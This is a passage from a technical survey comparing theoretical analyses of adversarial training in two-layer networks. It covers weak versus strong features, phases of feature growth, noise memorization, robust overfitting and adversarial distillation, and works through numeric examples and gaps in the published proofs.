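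Later that year, *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) divided the input into patches, as a convolutional network does. Each class has several features. Most images show all of them, but a small share μ of images lack some. A two-layer convolutional network tends to learn only some of a class's features and to fit the remaining training images by memorizing their noise. Its training error is zero and its test error is about μ/2. Averaging several networks with different random starts reduces the test error to at most 0.01μ, because different networks learn different features.

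*Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reduced the patch model to its simplest form. Each input has two patches. One contains yμ, the label times a fixed signal vector μ, and the other contains random noise ξ perpendicular to μ. A network can fit the training set by learning μ or by memorizing the noise vectors, but only learning μ works on new inputs.

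### From gradient descent to a few numbers

Cao and colleagues use filters w that act on both patches, with the activation max(0, z)^q for some q above 2 and a fixed second layer. Each gradient step adds multiples of the training patches to a filter, so a filter that votes for the positive class always has the form

w = w₀ + γ·μ/‖μ‖² + Σᵢ ρᵢ·ξᵢ/‖ξᵢ‖²,

where w₀ is its random starting value. The number γ measures signal learning, and ρᵢ measures how far the filter has memorized the noise of training example i. However many coordinates the input has, n + 1 numbers describe the change in each filter.

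Early in training the outputs are close to zero, so every example has about the same influence. Let s = ⟨w, μ⟩ and rᵢ = ⟨w, ξᵢ⟩. For filters with positive starting values, and leaving out constant factors that both equations share, these grow at the rates

s′ = ‖μ‖²·s^(q−1) and rᵢ′ = (‖ξᵢ‖²/n)·rᵢ^(q−1).

The factor 1/n appears because all examples contain the signal but only one contains ξᵢ.

For q above 2 such a quantity grows slowly for a long time and then shoots up. The time this takes is proportional to 1/(c·s₀^(q−2)), where c is the coefficient in the equation and s₀ the starting value. With random starting weights, s₀ is proportional to ‖μ‖ for the signal and to ‖ξ‖ for the noise. The signal therefore takes off after a time proportional to 1/‖μ‖^q and the noise after a time proportional to n/‖ξ‖^q, and the signal is first if

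n·(‖μ‖/‖ξ‖)^q > 1.

Once either one has grown large, the network fits the training set, the gradient becomes very small, and the other stays near its starting value.

Cao and colleagues prove this condition up to logarithmic factors. Test loss becomes small if it holds, whereas if the reverse holds, the network uses the noise to fit the training set and its test loss stays above a constant. With q = 3 and 1,000 training examples, the condition allows the noise to be up to ten times as long as the signal. However, the theorem for q = 3 also requires d to be of order m⁴n⁴ for m filters, which is 10^16 for ten filters and 1,000 examples. *Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks for XOR Data* (2023) extends the analysis to the ordinary ReLU, so the method does not require a polynomial activation, although using one makes it much easier to analyse which directions the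 network learns faster.

### Strong features and weak features

*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2025) applies the method to ℓ∞ attacks. It is separate from Li and Li's work on clean generalization and robust overfitting. Each class i has a strong (robust) feature uᵢ and a weak (non-robust) feature vᵢ, and every patch contains one of the two plus noise. Weak features have size β and fill most of the image, like a cat's fur texture. Strong features have a larger size α but occur in only a few patches, like the cat's ears.

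In their simulation an input has 16 patches, one with a strong feature of size 2 and fifteen with a weak feature of size 1. The attack radius is ε = 1.2. The activation is a smoothed ReLU, which is proportional to z^q for small positive z and linear for larger z, with q = 3. Let A be a filter's inner product with the strong feature of its class and B its inner product with the weak one. Early in training they grow in proportion to

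A^(q−1)·Σα^q and B^(q−1)·Σβ^q,

where the sums run over the patches that contain each feature. For q = 3 the sums are 2³ = 8 and 15·1³ = 15, so the weak feature grows faster.

The exponent determines how decisive this advantage is and even which feature has it. The table follows the growth equations from equal starting values.

| Exponent q | Strong sum | Weak sum | Growth of the slower feature by the time the faster one is 100 times its starting value |
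|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ReLU) | 2 | 15 | strong, 14-fold |
| 2 | 4 | 15 | strong, 3.4-fold |
| 3 | 8 | 15 | strong, 2.1-fold |
| 4 | 16 | 15 | weak, 4.0-fold |

With a ReLU, the network would learn both features in a ratio of up to 7.5 to 1. With q = 3, the strong feature has barely doubled when the weak one starts to grow rapidly. A lemma from Allen-Zhu and Li's work on ensembles shows that, for every q ≥ 3, the feature that falls behind grows by at most a factor polynomial in log d. At q = 4, the strong feature outgrows the weak one on the same data. Li and Li therefore assume that the weak features have the larger sum at some exponent τ ≥ 3, and their result covers values of q from 3 to τ.

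### Ordinary training learns the weak features

Li and Li prove in their first theorem that, as d grows, a network trained without an attacker reaches clean test error close to zero but robust test error close to 100 percent. The weak features grow to order log d, while the strong ones stay at order 1/√d up to logarithmic factors.

The attack that defeats this network subtracts βv_y, the weak feature of the true class y, from every weak patch and adds εv_y′, the weak feature of some other class y′. Each feature is a single coordinate of the patch, so no coordinate changes by more than ε. In the simulation, the weak evidence for the true class falls from 15 units to 0, and the evidence for the other class rises to 15 × 1.2 = 18. The strong feature is still there, but the network hardly reacts to it. The attack can be constructed without knowing the weights, which may explain why adversarial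 examples for one network often fool another.

The network is as fragile on its training inputs as on test inputs, so the loss of robustness here is not overfitting. More data would not help, because the weak features predict the label on clean inputs.

### Adversarial training in two phases

For adversarial training, Li and Li let the attacker take one gradient step that lowers the score of the true class. The attacker multiplies the gradient by a large constant, then clips each coordinate to [−ε, ε]. On a weak patch, the size of the attack is roughly proportional to the sum of B³ over the filters, so it is tiny at the start of training.

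*Phase 1.* The attack has little effect, and the weak features grow as in ordinary training.

*Phase 2.* Once the filters have learned the weak features to a certain size, the attack can cancel those features. In the simulation, the attack can move a coordinate by 1.2, which is enough to cancel a weak feature of size 1, so the filters stop learning it. The attack can only reduce the strong feature from 2 to 0.8. This lowers the strong feature's growth sum from 8 to 0.8³ = 0.51, so the filters learn it more slowly, but it is the only feature they are still learning. The learned strong features eventually reach order log d, while the learned weak features stay at or below a small negative power of d, up to logarithmic factors.

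According to the second theorem, the trained network has zero robust training error and near-zero robust test error against every ℓ∞ perturbation of radius ε. Such a network would not show robust overfitting, but the last step of the proof has a gap.

### An attack that the proof leaves out

Li and Li bound the scores of the other classes under attack to show that the true class keeps the highest score. Their bound does not account for an attacker who adds another class's strong feature. In the simulation, the attacker can lower the true class's strong feature to 0.8 and add 1.2 of another class's strong feature to all 16 patches. A network that relies equally on the strong features of both classes then gives the true class a score of 0.8 and the other class a score of 16 × 1.2 = 19.2.

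This attack works for any values that satisfy the paper's assumptions. Multiplying a filter's input by c > 1 multiplies its output by at most c³. The strong patches of the true class therefore contribute at most Σ(α/ε)³ times as much as a single patch in which the attacker has placed another class's strong feature. Weak features grow first only if Σα³ is below Σβ³, and the attack can cancel them only if ε is at least β. Together, these conditions make Σ(α/ε)³ smaller than the number of weak patches, so the network predicts the other class. If some classes have larger weights than others, the argument still holds for every class except possibly the one with the largest weights.

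Li and Li also ignore what remains of each filter's random starting weights in their proof. The starting weights have an ℓ1 norm of about 0.8√d, so an ℓ∞ attack could shift the filter's input by about 0.8ε√d, while the learned feature contributes only about log d. Adversarial training shrinks the remainder, but they do not show that it becomes small enough.

No classifier can have low robust error in the simulation. Inputs from different classes differ by about 2 in the strong-feature coordinates and by less elsewhere, and the attacker can move each input by up to 1.2 in every coordinate. The attacker can therefore move two inputs from different classes to the same point, except in about one pair in 200, where the noise makes them differ by too much. As a result, every classifier has a robust error of about 50 percent or more.

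The training attack only lowers the score of the true class, so the analysis of which features grow does not depend on the faulty step. The conclusion about robustness is plausible for attacks of that kind, but a network of this type would need a threshold to be robust to all ℓ∞ perturbations. Suppose the strong feature has size 2.4, the weak ones have size 1 and ε = 1.1. The weak features still grow first, since 2.4³ ≈ 13.8 is below 15. The true class's strong feature stays at 1.3 or more under attack, and a strong feature added by the attacker reaches at most 1.1, so a neuron that responds only to values above 1.2 would always detect the first and never the second.

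### *Feature Purification*

The network that Allen-Zhu and Li analyse has such thresholds. In their sparse-coding model, a linear classifier might add up all d features with weights of ±1. An ℓ2 attack of length τ can then change its output by τ√d, which is 100τ for d = 10,000. If neurons instead ignore features smaller than about half of 1/√k, a small attack can influence only the 28 or so features that are present, and the output changes by at most about 5.3τ.

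The network has two layers, ordinary ReLU activations with a little random noise added to their inputs, and a threshold that rises on a fixed schedule during training. Tracking inner products with the features is again enough to describe it. At the random start, a few neurons point slightly more towards one feature than the other neurons do. Gradient descent amplifies this difference until each of these few neurons consists mostly of one feature. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to winning a lottery.

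Ordinary training also adds a small amount of every other feature to each neuron. The weighted sum of all features always agrees in sign with the label, so moving a neuron in that direction lowers the loss a little at every step. The result is approximately

w ≈ M_j + (k/d)·Σ w*_i M_i,

where M_j is the neuron's main feature, the sum runs over the others, and w*_i is the weight of feature i in the labelling rule. Allen-Zhu and Li call the second part a dense mixture. For d = 10,000 and k = 28, its response to a typical clean input is around 0.003. A perturbation of length 1 that points exactly along the mixture produces a response of about 0.28, a hundred times as much. Clean inputs hardly ever look like the mixture, so clean training has no reason to remove it.

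Three results follow, all for large d and a number of training examples that is a high power of d.

- After ordinary training, clean error is close to zero, but robust error is close to 100 percent under ℓ2 attacks of radius k^(−0.5−10c) or more, where c is a small constant. This remains true with unlimited data.
- Adversarial training that starts from this network gives robust error close to zero at any radius up to k^(−0.5−c). The training attack can be a single gradient step, and the guarantee then covers every ℓ2 perturbation of that radius. The weights change only slightly, which is why the paper speaks of purifying existing features.
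- For ℓ∞ attacks, ordinary training fails at a radius of about k^(−2), and adversarial training succeeds at about k^(−1.75). This requires each feature to be concentrated in relatively few coordinates.

The ℓ2 result separates the two kinds of training only in very high dimensions. The two radii differ by a factor of k^(9c), which is 1.03 for k = 28 and c = 0.001. For ℓ∞, the factor is about k^0.25, or 2.3 for the same k. Allen-Zhu and Li also prove that constant-degree polynomials and the network's own neural tangent kernel have a robust error of nearly 50 percent even at a much smaller ℓ∞ radius, so a model has to learn features to be robust on these data.

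Starting adversarial training from an ordinarily trained network is unusual, but it seems to make little difference in practice. With a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, Allen-Zhu and Li measured 46.0 percent robust accuracy with this initialization and 45.7 percent with random weights.

To test where the fragility arises, they also froze the early layers of an adversarially trained ResNet-34 and retrained the later ones on clean images. Robust accuracy fell to zero, so good early features are not enough if the later ones are learned by clean training. This is consistent with the idea that clean training adds fragile components to whichever layers it trains, although the theorem covers only one layer of features.

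### Evidence from simulations and images

In their synthetic experiment, Li and Li saw the predicted phase change at around epoch 150. Before then, clean test accuracy was perfect and robust test accuracy was zero. Afterwards, the weak features stopped growing, and the strong features and robust accuracy began to increase. This result supports the account of feature growth but is weaker evidence of robustness, because Li and Li measured robust accuracy with PGD. Filters that are inactive on a patch have zero gradient there, so PGD can miss the attack that adds another class's strong feature. Any measured robust accuracy well above 50 percent would have to come from such misses.

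Photographs have no list of strong and weak features, so Li and Li constructed substitutes. They changed an artificial image until a reference network's internal representation of it matched that of a real image. They used an ordinarily trained reference network to make "weak-feature" images and an adversarially trained one to make "strong-feature" images. They then measured how well newly trained networks classified each kind. All figures are accuracies in percent, with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on the other two datasets.

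| Dataset | Training | Weak-feature images | Strong-feature images | Real images under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ordinary | 88.1 | 44.6 | 0.0 |
| MNIST | adversarial | 39.5 | 69.2 | 94.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 91.8 | 61.3 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 10.9 | 67.9 | 45.1 |
| SVHN | ordinary | 73.9 | 65.4 | 0.2 |
| SVHN | adversarial | 35.5 | 77.0 | 58.6 |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced weak-feature accuracy almost to the chance level of 10 percent but raised strong-feature accuracy by less than seven points, from 61.3 percent after ordinary training. The drop in weak-feature accuracy fits the theory well. The 61.3 percent fits it less well, because under the theorem, ordinary training learns almost nothing about strong features. The test is also partly circular, because one would expect an adversarially trained network to do well on images made to match another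 adversarially trained network.

A transfer experiment avoids some of this circularity. Li and Li perturbed CIFAR-10 images by up to 8/255 to bring their representation in a reference network closer to that of an image from another class, then tested them on a different network. An ordinarily trained network classified 80.4 percent of the perturbed dog images as cats when the reference was also ordinarily trained, and 9.6 percent when the reference was adversarially trained. For an adversarially trained network, the corresponding rates were 15.2 and 26.0 percent. Attacks through weak features thus transfer well between ordinarily trained networks, and adversarial training removes most of their effect.

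### What the assumptions make possible, and at what cost

Because the features are perpendicular, growth along one does not directly change the others, and each can be described by its own equation. Li and Li also place every feature on a single coordinate, so an ℓ∞ attack can change a feature by at most ε, the same as an ℓ2 attack on that patch. A real filter spreads its weights over many coordinates. If a unit-length feature covered all 27 values of a 3 × 3 colour patch evenly, the same ℓ∞ attack could change it by 5.2ε, and at ε = 1.2 it would erase the strong feature as well. Placing each feature on one coordinate therefore removes much of what makes ℓ∞ attacks powerful in high dimensions.

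Limiting the network to two layers and fixing the second makes each filter's update explicit. But unlike deep networks, such a network cannot build complex features out of simple ones. Li and Li name deeper networks as an important direction for further work.

Small starting weights keep the filters in the polynomial part of the activation, where the fastest-growing direction comes to dominate, and give all examples nearly equal influence at the beginning. The theorem uses starting weights with a standard deviation of 1/√d, which would be 0.1 in the simulation, where d = 100, but Li and Li used 0.01. With larger starting weights, more filters would begin in the linear part, and the fastest-growing direction would dominate less.

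The one-step attack gives a formula for the perturbation, which is the gradient multiplied by a constant. This perturbation is tiny while the weights are small, which produces phase 1. FGSM and the usual ℓ∞ version of PGD use only the sign of the gradient, so they reach full strength from the first epoch. Against these attacks, the weak features would not have the same early period of undisturbed learning. Li and Li also leave open the problem of extending the theory to multi-step attacks such as PGD.

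Letting the dimension tend to infinity makes random vectors nearly perpendicular and the largest starting values predictable, but it also hides constants that matter at realistic sizes. Li and Li write that strong features are much larger than the attack, but their detailed assumptions keep the number of patches and all feature sizes constant. With one strong patch among 16, ordinary training learns the weak feature first only if the strong feature is at most 15^(1/3), or about 2.5, times as large.

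The size of the training set is the assumption that matters most for robust overfitting. In both papers the number of examples N is polynomial in d. In Li and Li's proof, the noise of a single example enters each update with a factor of 1/N, so the filters learn almost none of it over the whole run. *Feature Purification* uses so many examples that training loss stays close to test loss. Neither setting allows a large robust generalization gap, so a proof of robust overfitting needs data in which memorizing the noise of individual examples lowers the training loss before the network has learned the robust signal.

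## Training dynamics of two-layer networks: three theorems compared

Three theorems describe adversarial training from random starting weights to a network that fits its training set, but they reach different conclusions about new inputs. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Li and Li, 2025) proves that the network memorizes noise and misclassifies about half of all new inputs under attack. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) proves that this happens if the training set contains a few examples whose signal the network cannot use, and that otherwise the network is robust. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and Arora, 2024) proves that a network can fit wrong labels and still be almost as robust as possible. All three papers study two-layer networks with a fixed second layer,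 but they differ in the attack's strength, the parts of the input it may change, and the norm that limits it.

### Li and Li's setting

Li and Li use patch data like those in the previous section. The signal patch is yαw\*, where w\* is a fixed unit vector and α is the signal strength. The noise in the other patches has standard deviation σ in each direction, so a noise patch with d coordinates has length about σ√d. All labels are correct, and the signal is longer than the noise by a factor that grows like a power of d.

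The activation is z^q, and the appendix gives the proof for q = 3. In that case, the network sums the cubes of the inner products between its filters and the patches. Its margin on an example has two parts, a signal score S from the signal patch and a noise score V from the other patches.

The training loss is a weighted average of the logistic loss on the clean example, with weight 1 − λ, and on the attacked one, with weight λ. During training, the attacker may change only the signal patch, and only along w\*. The worst attack then shrinks the signal from α to α − ε, and the margin becomes

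(1 − ε/α)³·S + V.

Li and Li set the radius ε just below α, so the attack leaves less than 1/√d of the signal, where d is the number of coordinates in a patch. For d = 2,500, ε is more than 0.98α.

### The three phases

Let n be the number of training examples, η the step size and σ₀ the standard deviation of the starting weights. Training goes through three phases, described here without constants or logarithmic factors.

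1. *The signal grows.* Let u be the largest inner product of any filter with w\*. Each step increases u by about ηα³u². After T₀ = 1/(ηα³σ₀) steps, u reaches order 1/α and the signal score reaches order 1.
2. *The signal stalls.* The network now classifies clean examples well, so their gradients fade. The attacked examples still have a high loss, but their gradient along w\* contains the factor (α − ε)³, which is tiny.
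3. *The network memorizes noise.* A filter's response v to the noise of one training example grows by about (ησ²d/n)·v² per step. After T₁ = n/(ησ₀σ³d^(3/2)) steps, every training example has a noise score of order 1. The attack cannot touch this score, so the adversarial training loss goes to zero.

The ratio of the two times is T₁/T₀ = n·(α/(σ√d))³, the same quantity that determines whether signal or noise dominates in the analysis by Cao and colleagues.

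Phase 1 depends on the clean part of the loss. Li and Li require λ < 1. This excludes adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues defined it, in which every training example is attacked. With λ = 1, the factor α³ in phase 1 would become (α − ε)³.

### Why robust test error ends near one half

At ε = 0.98α, the attack leaves 2 percent of the signal. The cubic activation reduces the signal score to 0.02³ = 8×10⁻⁶ of its clean value.

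For example, take 1,000 training examples and 1,000 filters, with one signal patch and one noise patch of 2,500 coordinates per input. Let α = 10, σ = 0.1 and σ₀ = 0.01, so noise patches have length 5. Suppose training ends with a signal score of 1, and a separate filter has memorized each training example's noise with a score of 1.

| Input | Signal score | Noise score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
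| Training example, clean | 1 | 1 | correct |
| Training example, attacked | 0.000008 | 1 | correct |
| New input, clean | 1 | about ±0.015 | correct |
| New input, attacked | 0.000008 | about ±0.015 | correct about half the time |

The noise in a new input is nearly perpendicular to every noise vector the network has memorized, so its score is small, about ±0.015, and as likely to be negative as positive. This noise score is still almost 2,000 times larger than the remaining signal score. Most of it comes from the random starting weights, but the memorized noise vectors alone would contribute about ±0.001, which is also far more than the remaining signal.

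The network in this example would be robust if its filters' inner products with w\* were 50 times larger, since the attacked signal score would then be 1. Training doesn't make them that large because memorizing the noise removes the loss first.

The outcome could be different with more data, because a larger n slows memorization but not the growth of the signal. By the growth rates above, if n exceeded about 5,000, the attacked examples would push the signal up to the required size before the network memorized their noise. Li and Li assume only that n is polynomial in d, but the step of their proof that bounds the total gradient from attacked examples needs an upper limit on n that their assumptions do not include.

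### What changes if the attacker may alter every patch

Li and Li restrict the attack to keep the optimization tractable, and the theorem's conclusion depends on this restriction. Under their assumptions, the noise patches are much shorter than the signal. An unrestricted ℓ2 attacker with a radius close to α could reverse a training example's noise and still have enough budget left to remove nearly all of the signal. The memorized score would change from 1 to −1, so the trained network would fail on its training set as well.

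Every network of this kind has a robust error of at least about 50 percent under the unrestricted attack. Swapping two patches of an input does not change the network's output, because every filter processes every patch. A positive input and a negative input with its signal moved to another patch are about 1.4α apart, so an attacker with radius 0.98α can move both to their midpoint, where the network must misclassify one of them. When the attacker can change only the signal, a network that has learned only w\* has a robust error of zero, so the theorem does show a failure of training for this attack.

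The choice of norm matters less. Li and Li define robustness for general ℓp attacks, but in their appendix they bound the robust test error for ℓ2. The lower bound also holds for ℓ∞, because an ℓ2 ball fits inside the ℓ∞ box of the same radius. The training error also stays low under ℓ∞ attacks if w\* lies along a single coordinate. If w\* is spread evenly over d coordinates, an ℓ∞ attack of radius ε can move the signal by ε√d, so the radius would have to be √d times smaller for the training error to stay low.

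### The simulation

Li and Li also trained such a network on 20 synthetic examples with two patches of 100 coordinates, using ten filters, σ = 1 and λ = 0.9. They observed the three phases, and at the end of training, accuracy on the training set was 100 percent with and without an attack. On new inputs, accuracy was 98.5 percent without an attack and 17.5 percent with one.

Li and Li list both the signal strength and the attack radius as 10. An ℓ2 attack of radius 10 can erase this signal and leave only noise, which carries no information about the label, so no classifier could have a robust accuracy above 50 percent. The theorem requires a radius slightly below α, so the listed 10 may be rounded. The measured robust accuracy of 17.5 percent is also well below the 50 percent expected if the attack only erased the signal. Li and Li evaluated the network with standard PGD, which probably changed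 the noise patches too. The simulation supports their account of the three phases, but it does not show how much of the poor robustness on new inputs comes from training.

### Lee and Chung's unlearnable examples

Lee and Chung keep the cubic network and the restricted training attack but use a much smaller radius, so the attack leaves most of the signal intact. They train only on attacked examples. Most training examples have the learnable feature u as their signal, but a few have the feature v instead. Each feature occupies a single coordinate. The network's weights for v are fixed at zero throughout training, so its output on an example with v depends only on the noise. Lee and Chung call these examples unlearnable.

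This constraint represents limited capacity. Lee and Chung motivate it with CIFAR-10 experiments in which small networks consistently fail on certain training images that larger ones can learn. In the theorem, however, the network cannot detect v because they impose the constraint, not because it has too few filters.

At test time the attacker may change every coordinate of every patch by up to ε, so the theorem concerns ordinary ℓ∞ attacks. Every test input contains the learnable feature. In both cases below, the network learns u within about 1/(ηα³σ₀) steps.

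- If every training example is learnable, the network's responses to noise stay as small as they were at the start, and robust test error goes to zero as d grows.
- If a few examples are unlearnable, the network memorizes the noise of at least one of them after about n/(ησ₀σ³d^(3/2)) steps, and robust test error ends at 50 percent or more, up to a vanishing term.

The difference comes from the gradients that remain once the network has learned u. A learnable example then has a large margin even under attack, so it has little further influence on the weights. An unlearnable example still has a high loss, and the network can lower it only by memorizing that example's noise.

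### How one memorized example makes the network vulnerable

Memorizing a single example can make a network vulnerable to attacks on new inputs. Suppose a patch has 10,000 coordinates, σ = 0.1, α = 10 and ε = 0.5. A noise patch ξ then has length about 10. A filter that has memorized ξ, with a response of 1, has weights of about ξ/100, whose ℓ1 norm is about 8. On any new input, an ℓ∞ attacker can move every coordinate of a noise patch by 0.5 against the signs of these weights. This changes the filter's response by about 4 and the network's output by about 4³ = 64. A signal score of 5 on the new input is too small to offset this change.

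Without the attack, the memorized filter is harmless because its response to new noise is only about 0.01. An ℓ2 attack of the same radius would also be harmless, since it could change the response by 0.05 and the output by about 0.0001. The vulnerability therefore arises because an ℓ∞ attack adds up small changes across many coordinates, as in the linear formula for the robust margin.

The same perturbation would also fool the network on its learnable training examples, because constructing it does not require a new input. Against an attack that changes only the signal patch, the network would be robust on new inputs as well. The theorem therefore compares a weak attack during training with a stronger one at test time. It does not establish a gap between training and test error under the same attack, which is the gap observed in Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10.

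If the training attack could also change every coordinate, the network could not fit the unlearnable examples. In the example, the largest of the 10,000 noise values is typically about 0.39, so an attack of radius 0.5 could set the whole noise patch to zero. The positive and negative unlearnable examples would then look identical to a network that does not respond to v. Lee and Chung's conditions guarantee that ε exceeds every noise value, so this holds wherever the theorem applies. Lee and Chung regard the restricted attack as an idealized setting and argue that if distillation fails even there, the cause must be the supervision on unlearnable examples. The proof supports this for networks trained with their attack, but it does not establish what training against a full ℓ∞ attack would do.

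### Confident and uncertain teachers

Adversarial distillation trains a student network to match the output probabilities of an already robust teacher network. To explain why a more robust teacher sometimes produces a less robust student, Lee and Chung compare two teachers that are both confident and correct on learnable examples.

Because the first teacher can use v, its probabilities are very close to 0 or 1 even on the unlearnable examples. The student's gradients therefore differ from those of ordinary adversarial training by an amount that shrinks exponentially in d. The student memorizes noise and ends with a robust test error of at least about 50 percent.

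The second teacher does not use v and assigns each label a probability of one half on unlearnable examples, so the student's loss on such an example is lowest when its output is zero. If the output is 0.01 in favour of the correct label, ordinary training pushes it further in that direction with a gradient of 0.4975, while training with this teacher pushes it back towards zero with a gradient of 0.0025. The student's responses to noise therefore stay small, and its robust test error goes to zero.

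The guarantee for the uncertain teacher covers a limited training time, but that time is about 1/(mP·(σ₀σ√d)³) times as long as ordinary training needs to memorize noise, where m is the number of filters and P the number of patches. With ten filters, two patches and σ₀ = 10⁻⁵ in the example above, the factor is 50 billion. The uncertain teacher prevents overfitting by keeping the student from fitting the unlearnable examples, so the student's training error on them never reaches zero.

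### The exact regime

The appendix lists nine conditions. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the most restrictive ones are these:

- The number of coordinates d is at least m²P²n².
- The signal strength α is at least σ√d/n^(1/3), which lets the network learn the signal before the noise.
- The radius ε is at least σm√P, but well below both α and 1/(mσ₀d).
- The number of filters m is at least of order log n and at most a power of log d, and the number of patches P is bounded.
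- The number of unlearnable examples lies between a large constant C and log(d)/C.

The last condition is restrictive. Even with 10¹² coordinates, log d is about 28, so the theorem allows fewer than 28 unlearnable examples, however large the training set is.

The lower limit on the radius ensures that a memorized filter lets the attacker outweigh the signal, even when all m filters have learned that signal. The upper limit 1/(mσ₀d) ensures that the random initial weights do not already make the network vulnerable.

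Lee and Chung also simulated their model, with 200 training examples, four patches of 100 coordinates, 80 filters, α = 5, σ = 0.4 and ε = 0.5. As they increased the share of unlearnable examples, robust test accuracy collapsed under ordinary adversarial training and under the confident teacher, although robust training accuracy reached 100 percent. With the uncertain teacher, test accuracy stayed high. These settings are far from satisfying the proof's conditions, which would require about four billion coordinates and a radius of at least 64 even with all constants set to 1. The simulation suggests that the effect extends beyond the conditions of the theorem.

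### Wang, Zhang and Arora's interpolating networks

In the model of Wang and colleagues, each input is a sum yμ + ξ, rather than having signal and noise in separate patches. Here μ is the signal vector and ξ is noise with independent coordinates of size at most about 1. Up to a fraction β of the labels may be wrong. Training uses the logistic loss on attacked examples only, and the attacker may make any ℓ2 perturbation of length up to ε, both in training and at test time.

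The theorem covers ReLU and leaky ReLU activations as well as a class of smooth ones. Up to constants and logarithms, its main assumptions are:

- d is at least n‖μ‖² and at least n²;
- ‖μ‖² is at least √(d/n) for non-smooth activations, and at least √d for smooth ones;
- β is below a small constant;
- the starting weights and the step size are small enough for the first step to dominate the initial behaviour of the network;
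- ε is at most ‖μ‖.

With high probability, the trained network then has a robust training error of zero, wrong labels included. Its clean test error is at most

β + 2·exp(−c·n‖μ‖⁴/d)

for a constant c that depends on the noise distribution. If ε is below about ‖μ‖²√(n/d), its robust test error is at most

β + 2·exp(−c·(‖μ‖²√(n/d)/C − ε)²),

where C is another constant.

The quantity ‖μ‖²√(n/d) is roughly the network's average margin on new inputs divided by the length of its weights, which is the distance an ℓ2 attacker has to move an input to change its classification. With d = 1,000,000 coordinates, n = 50 examples and ‖μ‖ = 63, this distance is about 28 if C = 1. An attack of length 10 then adds almost nothing to the unavoidable error β.

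The proof works because adversarial training stays close to ordinary training at these radii and the network behaves almost like a linear model. As in the linear proof by Chen and colleagues, the mislabelled examples never dominate training. Wang and colleagues object that the linear proof did not show that training reaches a small robust training error. Their proof shows that it does, and in it the network classifies every training example correctly after the first step.

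They also give a lower bound that holds for every classifier. With Gaussian noise, the robust error is at least

β + ½(1 − 2β)·Φ(ε − ‖μ‖)

for ε below ‖μ‖, where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. For β = 0.1 and ‖μ‖ = 5, this is 10.0 percent at ε = 0.5 and 16.3 percent at ε = 4. From ε = ‖μ‖ onwards, the robust error is at least 50 percent for every classifier, because the attack can erase the signal.

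In simulations with 10 percent label noise, about 1,000 coordinates and attacks of 5 to 15 percent of the signal length, robust training loss went to zero and robust test error approached 10 percent. Robust test error was higher for weaker signals, more coordinates and stronger attacks, as the theorem predicts.

### Two further theorems on radius and signal

*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* proves its theorem for patch data similar to Li and Li's, but with an attacker who may perturb every patch by up to ε in ℓ2 distance. All labels are correct. The transformer's attention layer sets how much weight each patch gets. If ε is below about ‖μ‖/log d_h, where d_h is the width of the attention layer, training resembles clean training and the network learns to attend to the signal. If ε is larger, up to a constant fraction of ‖μ‖, the attack cancels the updates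 to the attention layer, so the patch weights stay nearly uniform and the transformer behaves like a linear model.

In both cases the robust training loss becomes small and the robust test error is at most

exp(−c·(‖μ‖ − ε)²/σ²).

The second case requires more examples. The quantity n·‖μ‖²/(σ²d), where σ√d is the length of the noise, must be at least a constant in the first case and at least a constant divided by the target training loss in the second. The theorem gives no such guarantee for radii close to or above ‖μ‖.

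A theorem by Wei and colleagues also has a threshold in the radius. Their model has one weight for features that belong to a single class and another for features that several classes share. Adversarial training makes both weights positive below the threshold, but above it the weight for shared features is zero and only the other stays positive. The theorem compares the solutions of adversarial training at different radii and does not describe how the weights change during training. Like the other theorems, it shows that a stronger attack can change which features the network uses.

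### Why the results do not contradict one another

The table summarizes the conditions under which each theorem holds. "Full" means that the attacker may change the whole input.

| Theorem | Attack in training | Attack at test time | Radius | Problematic training examples | Final robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Li | signal only | signal only, ℓ2 | almost the whole signal | none | about 50% |
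| Lee and Chung, first case | signal only | full, ℓ∞ | small part of the signal, above the noise in each coordinate | none | near 0 |
| Lee and Chung, second case | signal only | full, ℓ∞ | same | a few without a usable signal | at least about 50% |
| Wang and colleagues | full, ℓ2 | full, ℓ2 | below about ‖μ‖²√(n/d) | a small share β with wrong labels | near β |
| Vision transformer | full, ℓ2 per patch | full, ℓ2 per patch | up to a constant fraction of the signal | none | near 0 |

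Li and Li's theorem and the first case of Lee and Chung's theorem have nearly the same data, network and training attack, but opposite outcomes, mainly because the attack radius differs. At ε = 0.05α, an attacked example keeps 86 percent of its signal score, so the network can fit it by learning the signal. At ε = 0.98α, an attacked example keeps only 8×10⁻⁶ of its score, and affects training much as one of Lee and Chung's unlearnable examples would. The cubic activation makes the difference more extreme, since a linear activation would preserve 2 percent of the score at this larger radius.

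Lee and Chung's second case and the theorem of Wang and colleagues both involve examples that the network can fit only by memorizing their noise. Under a small ℓ2 attack, the memorized noise is harmless because the perturbation is short compared with a noise vector. An ℓ∞ attack is much longer in ℓ2 norm, so the guarantee of Wang and colleagues carries over to ℓ∞ with its radius divided by √d. In the example with a million coordinates, this gives a radius of 0.028, while the noise in each coordinate has size 1. Since d is at least n‖μ‖², the converted radius is at most about 1/√n. Lee and Chung's proof requires a radius larger than the noise in any coordinate, so the two results do not overlap.

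Wang and colleagues write that their theorem does not contradict robust overfitting, because it assumes a specific data distribution and limits the attack. They cite experiments in which small radii prevented overfitting. Robust overfitting probably also occurs at some radii in their model. Training fits the data robustly for every radius up to ‖μ‖, but the guarantee for new inputs covers only much smaller radii. With the same million coordinates, 50 examples and ‖μ‖ = 63, an ℓ2 attack of length 40 would fool the simple linear classifier from the section on linear models on almost every new input but on none of its training examples. The ideal classifier would withstand this attack. The robust generalization gap is therefore large even though training and new inputs face the same attack, with no restriction on what the attacker may change. Wang and colleagues do not prove that their networks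 behave this way, and they name attacks of moderate strength as the next problem.

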